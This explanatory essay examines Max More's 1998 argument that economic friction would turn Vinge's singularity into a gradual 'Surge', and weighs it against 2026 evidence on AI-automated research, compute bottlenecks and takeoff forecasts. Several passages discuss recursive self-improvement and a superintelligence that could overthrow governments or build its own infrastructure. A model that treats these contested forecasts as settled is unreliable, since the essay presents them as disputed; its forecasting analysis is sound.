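# Max More's "Singularity Meets Economy": the argument that economic friction would slow a singularity

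## Vinge's singularity and More's alternative, a surge

"Singularity Meets Economy" is a short 1998 essay by Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to lengthen human life and raise human intelligence. More wrote it in answer to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Vinge had forecast that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within about thirty years, and that the progress that followed would be too fast and too strange for anyone living beforehand to foresee or understand. He called this the Singularity. More also expected superhuman intelligence, but thought it would have to work through companies, institutions and other people, which would slow it to nearer their own pace. He called the result a Surge, in which progress accelerates strongly but stays continuous.

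### The intelligence explosion

The reasoning behind Vinge's forecast predates it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes Good's passage as the basic argument.

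Good's argument holds whether each new generation of machine takes an afternoon or forty years to design. Vinge (1993) added dates and a pace in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes: a single computer or a large network becoming aware, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

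Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the singularity would be fast. Animals can rarely adapt faster than natural selection works, he wrote, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations much faster would outpace humans in the same way. It would also create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale".

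Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that last phrase. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so infinitely many redesigns fit within two years. Now suppose the redesigns take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on. Each is still quicker than the last, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many redesigns are finished, though about 12,000 would take place in the first ten years. Both sequences fit Vinge's description, but only the first has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Anders Sandberg, who surveyed such models for *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), makes the general point that Vinge's argument yields either a singularity or only acceleration, depending on the exact form of the equation.

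Vinge described the Singularity in words rather than with an equation, and More opens his essay by quoting him. Vinge wrote that because the Singularity involves an "intellectual runaway", it would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution. It might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He could describe what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that" only by analogy with the rise of humankind. The old rules would disappear, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". More argues against a transition this fast, but in the same passage Vinge also makes a much milder claim, that developments once thought to lie a million years off would likely happen in the next century.

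### The discussion of 1998

More was writing for a symposium by correspondence organized by the economist Robin Hanson. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity tended to range too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. He limited each comment to 1,500 words (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen people accepted. Those who were invited but did not write included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. The economists' absence left the economics to Hanson and More. Vinge replied to the thirteen, and an open debate ran on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September.

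Extropy Online, the institute's web magazine, published the comments and replies later that year with selections from the debate. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reproduces eight of the comments, including More's. It appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which More edited with Natasha Vita-More. A credit line in that book gives the original date as 2000, but the exchange took place in 1998.

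In his essay, More questions two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reaches the human level. He objects that thinking faster is different from having better ideas about intelligence, and says large improvements might take "years or decades or even centuries". The second is that everything will change within "hours or days or, at most, a few weeks" once something smarter than humans exists, a slightly more extreme view than the passage he quotes from Vinge, which says a "month or two". He responds by pointing to money, cooperation and the slowness of physical and organisational change. He concludes, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

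More had "no doubt" that AI would reach the human level at some point, though most people to whom Vinge had presented the singularity were reluctant to accept this. More also agreed with Good that one superintelligence would make the next easier to build, but he disputed Vinge's timetable.

### Which singularity More rejects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also contributed to the discussion, drew distinctions that help place More's position. He wrote that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things, and that Vinge seemed to believe in all of them without making clear which were part of the definition.

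| Bostrom's term | What it means | Vinge in 1998 | More in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verticality | A time when technological development becomes extremely fast | A plausible side effect | Rejects it |
| Superintelligence | The creation of superhuman artificial intelligence | Plausible after a few more years of technical progress | Accepts it, but doubts that it follows quickly from human-level AI |
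| Unpredictability | A time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows from physics | Defends it, with growing sympathy for a milder version | Largely leaves it alone |

Most of the other critics focused on different points. Bostrom, Hanson and the physicist Michael Nielsen doubted Unpredictability, the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge remarked in his replies that this claim had drawn more criticism than any other. More's argument bears on it only indirectly. If the old rules last for years after a superintelligence appears, people can presumably keep using them to make predictions during that time. But More does not draw that inference, and his argument does not need it.

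The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the argument closest to More's. He said that any singularity becomes non-singular once a resistive term enters the equation, and that some resistance always exists. Vinge answered that it would be interesting to see how the "resistive term" would appear. More's essay can be read as a reply, since it names places in the economy where resistance would arise.

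Vinge's direct reply barely addressed More's argument. He spent most of it on a possibility More had not raised, that machines might never reach human level because large software systems keep failing. He wrote two sentences on the speed of the transition. In them, he referred More to an earlier reply, where he had inferred a "superfast" change from the pattern of past progress, and added that a slow transition, or soft takeoff, would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

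This did not satisfy Hanson. On the second day of the open debate, Hanson (1998) argued in *Clarifying Timing Claims* that timing was the whole difference between Vinge and everybody else. Many people would grant that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting a few years, and Hanson noted that he and More had both challenged that timing. On 16 September, Vinge (1998) restated his position in *Vinge responds* as two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years' technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim mentions speed. Hanson gave up the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle" in a message that Michael Lorrey (1998) quotes. He admitted that he had wrongly supposed Vinge's concept was specific enough for a focused debate.

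A Surge could count as a Singularity under Vinge's two-point definition, because it includes superhuman intelligence and does not rule out progress that earlier people could not follow. At most, More had refuted Vinge's forecast about pace, which Vinge did not treat as essential.

### What a Surge is

The 1998 essay uses the word "Surge" only at the end and does not define it. The fullest definition is in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a written dialogue between More and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. By then More no longer contrasted the Surge with the singularity, but listed it as one of three kinds of singularity. The other two were the "wall" or prediction horizon, past which nobody can say anything useful, and the "AI-Singularity", in which machines improve themselves beyond human reach and humans have no guaranteed place.

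More wrote that in a Surge, technological progress continues to accelerate, "rapidly but not discontinuously transforming the human condition", and the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity". He thought the change still deserved to be called a singularity because it would be a brief phase transition by historical standards, and because the posthuman life that followed would be largely, perhaps completely, incomprehensible to people as they are now. The Surge therefore keeps much of Unpredictability but drops Verticality. Different people could also be at different stages at the same time. For example, More thought it fairly likely that very long lives would arrive before superintelligence.

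Kurzweil replied with a mathematical model in which *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. If power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power, then d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, and *W* grows exponentially. It doubles at regular intervals and is finite on every date. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had objected in earlier correspondence that separate inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip that doubles the speed together make a computation four times as fast. On that assumption *V* = e^*W*, and the equation d*W*/d*t* = e^*W* has the solution *W* = log(−1/*t*), which climbs slowly while *t* is far below zero and becomes infinite at *t* = 0. The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Kurzweil then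 noticed that *W* also becomes infinite in finite time in his own version if spending on computers rises along with knowledge. Total computing power is then *W*², and with a constant added to the growth rate the solution is *W* = tan *t*, which becomes infinite at *t* = π/2.

Kurzweil concluded that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates the "wall" from the "surge", and that the surge was the conservative view. He was right about the equations, but his surge is steeper than More's. Kurzweil meant an exponential, or a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. More was willing to believe that such a curve described the invention of new technologies, at least those driven by computation, but doubted that it described "their full implementation and effects". He expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different rates, with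 the slower parts holding back the faster ones. Kurzweil's equations model knowledge and computing power, and have no variable for how long a firm takes to reorganise.

More said the braking factors might delay the transition "by only a couple of years, or perhaps by 20", though he had no formal way to model them. He placed the posthuman transition no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil, who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045, reckoned that they were perhaps five years apart. Their close agreement on dates, despite their disagreement about the shape of the curve, suggests that by 2002 More's objection had become mainly that the change would feel gradual and uneven, and much less that it was far off.

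In 2009 More set the idea in a grid of ten scenarios, with five levels of change that each have a voluntary and an authoritarian version. The Surge fits level 4, constrained exponential change, in which technology compounds but the rest of society keeps the total effect below what the technology alone could deliver. Level 5 lacks that constraint, so the boundary between the two levels is the point in dispute with Vinge. The grid also separates how fast the world changes from whether people have a choice in it, a question the 1998 essay does not address.

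More returned to the subject in 2025 with a series in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, including "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August. In the August essay he again separates the meanings of "singularity", this time using initials. He asks whether to expect an "IE" once machines reach human level or beyond, and whether people can do anything to keep "AC" while avoiding an IE and a "PH". The letters fit intelligence explosion, accelerating change and prediction horizon. Acceleration without an explosion is what More earlier called the Surge, so the core of his definition has held since 1998. His attitude has changed, though. In 2002 he counted the incomprehensibility of posthuman life as part of a transition he was looking forward to. He now treats the prediction horizon as something to avoid if possible, and the pace of change as partly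 a matter of choice.

The definition of the Surge is loose, as an exchange beneath the essay shows. A reader doubted that change was accelerating at all, noting that American productivity rose 110 percent in the 35 years up to 1985 but only 79 percent in the 35 years after that. Someone, apparently More, conceded in reply that there was no trend toward faster economic growth and no sign yet of one from AI, but added that many enthusiasts expect a phase change instead of a smooth exponential. More had called the Surge a phase change in 2002, but he also said then that accelerating progress in many fields strongly implied it. Slowing productivity growth is evidence against a Surge that is the steep part of a curve the world is already on, but it is little evidence either way about a phase change still to come.

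## Would human-level AI soon produce superintelligence?

More's first doubt concerns the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He did not number his points, but the argument has four premises:

1. Speeding up a human-level mind produces only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind, is a separate achievement. A dog that thinks very fast still cannot play chess.
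2. A fast mind still depends on slow things. It needs the cooperation of slower minds, and it has to run experiments and wait for the results.
3. Human researchers already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. AIs at the same level should do no better, because a community of people can match one fast thinker by dividing up the work.
4. Progress therefore needs better ideas about intelligence, and without them faster thinking changes little.

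More expected human-level AI to come and later steps to be easier, and he granted that speeding up such an AI would be easy. He also thought that millions of fast minds working together would bring rapid improvements, but not a sudden break.

The failure of human researchers so far is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose people would need 500 years to work out how to build a mind that is better in kind. AIs that think a thousand times faster would need six months, if thinking were the only thing that took time. More's case therefore depends heavily on experiments and slower collaborators holding the AIs back. It is also hard to reconcile with his confidence that people will build human-level AI. That would take many new ideas about intelligence, and he does not explain why such ideas should run short at the human level.

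### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist later known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, also commented in the 1998 discussion. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a longer follow-up, he called More's doubt "the best objection raised" and answered it in detail.

He first argued that a "human-level" AI would exceed the human level, because it would have every human ability and keep the abilities that computers already have. He called this combination the AI Advantage. As an example, he imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue, to produce a Kasparov who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and also examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI could also have a built-in sense for program code, as people have a visual cortex for shapes, and use it to rewrite its own code. People have no such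 sense and cannot rewrite their brains.

Yudkowsky then described a feedback loop between intelligence, efficiency and power. Power is the available computing hardware, which stays roughly fixed in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent AI can optimise its code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent still. The outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If one unit of added intelligence leads to another half unit, then a quarter, and so on, the total approaches two units and the AI stalls. If each unit leads to at least one more, the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky called the point where this begins the Transcend Point. He guessed that an AI would get stuck below the human level while it could tune its code but did not yet understand its own architecture, and that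 it would pass the human level quickly once it did.

He was less sure of this than his later reputation might suggest, and wrote repeatedly that More "could be right". He also strengthened More's argument by noting that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a level at which every kind of mind gets stuck. But he answered that genes and early development, rather than human intelligence, wire human brains, so people have never been in a loop of self-improvement that could have stalled. If he is right, the record of human cognitive science is poor evidence about a machine that can edit itself.

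The objection is stronger on hardware. Yudkowsky thought that if the first human-level AI already used all the computing power its builders could get, it might stay at that level for years, through two or three more doublings of hardware power. He put the upper limit at ten years, though he gave no calculation and described the whole essay as a series of educated guesses. Ten years is also within More's range, which began at "years", so the two men do not disagree about timing at the slow end of Yudkowsky's forecast. When they debated again online on 9 January 2026, they argued mainly about the dangers of AI and hardly about speed, judging by Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

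Vinge mostly answered More by discussing how AI might never reach the human level. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining the failure with "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, and he applied it only to progress up to human level. The law would also slow progress beyond that level, so it supports More's argument more than it rebuts it. Vinge said he would bet on failure if programmers went on building software by deterministic engineering, but he thought the Singularity was likely if the most powerful systems came to resemble animals. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, and they are much closer to Vinge's animals.

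### Mathematics, where thinking needs no laboratory

AI systems now do enough research to allow an imperfect test of More's premises. The test is imperfect because the best systems of 2026 far exceed people at some tasks and lag behind them at others, so there is no clear date on which AI reached the human level. Mathematics is a useful place to start because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check the finished proof.

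In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. In November, Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

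Generations of mathematicians had divided up the work on these problems without solving them. In mathematics, at least, a large amount of fast thinking made a major difference, but it may have depended on new ideas from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Alpöge says he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude outpaced him near the end. Both cases leave some doubt about how much the machines contributed to the new ideas, which More thought would be scarce.

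More was writing about research on intelligence, and success in mathematics might not carry over to it. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), argues that it will. Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value new concepts more than settled conjectures, but AI companies mainly want recipes that train better models, even if no one can explain why they work. One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

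Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, is more doubtful. He took part in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted in September. According to Zhang's Chinese account of it, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill distinguishes research with a measurable goal, which AI can automate, from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text, a leap of intuition that O'Neill thinks no optimisation would have produced. If further progress needs another such leap and AI cannot make it, progress could stall, which is More's fourth premise in modern terms. Even so, O'Neill and the other two guests found it credible that AI researchers would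 become ten times as productive within two years.

### Whether experiments hold back automated AI research

AI research also differs from mathematics in that researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Training takes computing power and time, so More's point about waiting for experiments applies directly.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, with a figure of 1.4 times if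 the comparison includes other companies' models. It also reports that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding bears most directly on More and is also the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Still, the result was higher than some specialists had predicted. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

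To double the pace of progress, AI must multiply researchers' labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and its training compute (the computing power used to train it), so for software alone to double overall progress, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of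 about twelve.

If this is right, a tenfold gain in labour produces only a twofold gain in progress. The need for experiments explains much of the difference, so More identified a real constraint. But he also thought a community of people could match a fast mind, and Cotra disagrees. She compares the researchers to people in a "time warp bubble" who live through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

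How long the brake holds depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Imagine a lab where labour and experiments initially count equally. Its computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies its labour. In the standard formula, its total research effort grows by these factors:

| Labour grows by a factor of | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
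|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Any amount, however large | Never above 2 | No limit | No limit |

Cotra's calculation assumes σ = 1. If σ is lower, adding AI researchers can speed up progress only to a limit, because even an unlimited number of brilliant ones would soon be waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the labs shifted strongly towards it. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing power quite easily. They then assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models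 grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, unless each improvement in algorithms makes further improvements so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. They find that exception implausible. They cannot tell from their data which estimate of σ is right. Lacking better figures, they assumed that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments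 never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be large. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses one reason they might have to be. On this argument, breakthroughs such as the transformer show their benefits only at large scale, so AI researchers with small experiment budgets could miss them. This also weakens the lesson Patel draws from the transformer, since people might have had the idea two years earlier without being able to tell how good it was.

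In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give rough figures for Yudkowsky's question of whether each gain is large enough to sustain the next. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms affects the rate of further improvement directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find, and indirectly, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more of the research. If the two effects together raise that rate by more than 1 percent, progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. They calculate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and rising. On those figures, AI has not reached Yudkowsky's Transcend Point.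 Even if it does, a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken this feedback again.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) comes closer to predicting an explosion. In its model, AI has to take over more research tasks and also do them with less computing power, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. But the model does not include the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents this acceleration, so the 49 percent figure assumes that More's second premise does not apply.

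*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, takes the same view of the uncertainty. The limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. Meanwhile, automation is advancing quickly. The paper's summary cites Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

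### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in an interview that there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

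Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is closer to More's view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that software improvements alone will set off an explosion within three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He accepts that better AI will use a fixed stock of computing power and data more efficiently, but thinks there is too little evidence to expect this loop to continue for many orders of magnitude before it stalls. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance of an explosion within three years above 50 percent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data to learn, would then disappear relatively quickly.

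Erdil describes the explosion he doubts as something like ten years of progress in six months. That is much slower than the hours or weeks More argued against in 1998, but faster than the years, decades or centuries More thought large improvements might take.

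## How the economy and institutions would slow a superintelligence

Max More thought that even if an intelligence explosion produced a superintelligence within a few weeks, the rest of the world would still change gradually. He was more confident of this than of his doubt about the explosion itself, because a superintelligence would have to act through an economy that mostly moves at a human pace.

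### What a superintelligence would have to wait for

More named four sources of delay, or friction: money, cooperation, physical change and the pace of organisations. He did not work through a case, but an invented one shows how they add up. A superintelligence designs a much better battery in an afternoon. To make it, the superintelligence needs money, which it has to earn, borrow or raise from investors. Mining firms have to sell it lithium, a landowner has to sell it a site and officials have to approve the factory. Builders then have to put up the factory, and engineers have to charge and discharge the first batteries hundreds of times to see how quickly they wear out. Carmakers still have to redesign their cars around the battery, and they plan models years ahead.

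More thought a superintelligence would make other processes faster, "fractionally speeding up the whole economy", but would itself mostly work at the speed of the slower organisations around it.

George Hotz, whose company comma makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, describes the physical delays in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). His examples include suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the soldering oven. A boat from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make, however clever the customer is. But a customer can pay for air freight, so the shipping delay is partly a matter of price. It is harder to pay for a chip to be made faster, though a more intelligent designer might need fewer attempts. Getting a chip right on the first try instead of the fifth would cut the total wait from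 15 months to three, even if the factory ran no faster.

Max More thought superintelligences' effect on the economy would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He expected that one or a few would not speed up the economy much, and that even a very advanced one would make no dramatic difference beside billions of technologically augmented people and the corporations that link them.

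More allowed some exceptions. Purely intellectual work might face fewer constraints, as the recent proofs in mathematics suggest. Physical change could be fast if robotics and full nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, already existed when the superintelligence arrived. Superintelligence could also spread quickly if it came from joining people more closely to machines. More insisted that this would still be only "more rapid" change and not a Singularity. But he thought this route was the most likely, so economic friction would be relatively weak in the future he most expected.

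### The slowest step

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of limit. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 70 for thinking and 30 for everything else. (The figures are an illustration, not More's.) If the thinking becomes 100 times faster and the rest does not change, the project takes 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 days, which is about 3.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the other 30 days. The philosopher David Thorstad uses similar reasoning against the intelligence explosion itself. Riley Harris explains in a summary of Thorstad's paper that one hard-to-improve component can hold back the whole process.

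This result depends heavily on the 30 days staying fixed:

| How much faster the other 30 days become | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 30.7 days | 3.3 times |
| 2 times | 15.7 days | 6.4 times |
| 10 times | 3.7 days | 27 times |
| 100 times | 1 day | 100 times |

Even the top row's 3.3-fold speedup would count as a Surge if it applied to every project in the economy, because ten years of development would fit into three. To rule out the lower rows, More would have to explain why a superintelligence could not shorten the slow steps or avoid them.

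### Could a superintelligence build its own economy?

Benford wrote that people who passed through a singularity would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge replied that they would plausibly "soon have their own infrastructure". If so, the slow organisations More described would matter only early on. But Vinge did not estimate how long that early period would last, or explain how the superhumans would get their first factories.

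Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more detailed forecast of this kind in 2025. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes it as a set of feedback loops in which AI improves research, which produces better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Altman imagined that people would have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that robots could then run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots. Existing supply chains would therefore determine how fast the first million could be built, and growth after that would depend on how quickly the robots could double their number. A million robots would pass a billion after ten doublings, which would take ten years if they doubled every year and ten months if they doubled every month.

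Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would make even this unnecessary. He expected a self-improving AI to quickly pass the human level and stop only when it was intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", technology that could quickly manufacture huge amounts of computing power. More had made an exception for nanotechnology only if it came before the superintelligence, but Yudkowsky thought the superintelligence would soon invent it, and Bostrom agreed. Who is right depends on whether a superintelligence could get from a design to a working molecular factory without a long series of experiments on ordinary equipment.

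Neither side had good evidence on this. In *Singularity*, an email to the Extropians list, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to define "short time" and "rapidly" more precisely. Yudkowsky answered that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and relied on Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised it. He estimated that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first AI with superhuman scientific ability, but gave no calculation for the manufacturing.

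Yudkowsky linked a sharp rise in computing power to several abilities, including solving the protein folding problem, designing better circuits and helping with nanomanufacturing. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but no molecular factories have followed. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool and not a superintelligence. It does show that solving a major scientific problem does not necessarily change manufacturing much.

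### Forced adoption, sunk costs and regulation

In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge also predicted that new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that "adoption will be forced", even where firms had invested enormous sums in older ones. He admitted that the owners of the old infrastructure might regard this as a disaster.

Ordinary economics supports him if the improvement is large enough. Suppose a factory makes goods for $100 each, of which $40 covers the cost of building the factory. That $40 is a sunk cost, because the firm has already spent it. If a new factory could make the same goods for $80 each, including construction, the firm would still do better to keep the old one, which costs only $60 per item to run. But if the new factory could make them for $50, the firm would have to switch or lose its customers to a competitor that did. Firms therefore put off modest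 improvements until old equipment wears out, but competition forces them to adopt very large ones sooner.

In *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009), More later added sunk costs to his argument, listing them among the factors favouring a Surge over a Singularity, along with adoption rates, organisational inertia, cognitive biases, activist opposition and the costs of regulation and bureaucracy. He also listed the possibility that nobody would manage to build superintelligent AI, which concerns the first half of his argument.

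Opposition and regulation are the hardest items on this list for Vinge to answer. He argues that competition would force adoption, but a government can forbid the competitor. More's example was nuclear power in the United States, where a working technology spread much less than its supporters had hoped. But France made nuclear power a national priority in 1974 and was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from it by 1990. Political friction can therefore vary greatly between countries, and a government that feared falling behind a rival could remove much of it.

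### Copies and new firms

More's argument about the number of superintelligences is weaker if superintelligence is software. A company that can run one AI can run as many copies as its computers can handle, and OpenAI has already used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. The number of superintelligences could therefore grow very quickly until chips ran short. More said that the speed of change would depend strongly on that number.

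Copies could also get around slow organisations. They could staff a new bank or carmaker, with no old equipment or established habits and little need to recruit, instead of waiting for an existing one to reorganise. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) considers an extreme case, a company whose tools help improve one another until it can enter and dominate most industries. He points out that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and counts at most three in human history that substantially raised the world economy's growth rate.

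A new firm would still need customers, suppliers, premises and licences. It would gain most in software, where it could reach customers immediately over the internet, and least in fields such as medicine and construction. The friction More describes would slow some industries much more than others, which is close to the uneven progress he came to expect.

### Computers, electricity and productivity

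As one piece of historical evidence, More wrote in 1998 that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the last few years, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. The economist Robert Solow had made the puzzle famous in 1987 by remarking that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

American productivity figures support the claim of a delay. The economist Chad Syverson reports in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994 and 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004. More was writing early in the faster period. Growth then fell to about 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, and official figures put it at a little under 2 percent from late 2019 to mid-2025. Ten years of growth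 at 2.8 percent instead of 1.5 percent leaves output per hour about 14 percent higher, a substantial gain but far from a transformation.

Computers kept improving after 2004, so the end of the boom is evidence against any simple link between computing power and economic growth. The boom's end also fits More's later description of the Surge. *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as expecting a surge that "might trail off", or perhaps a series of surges.

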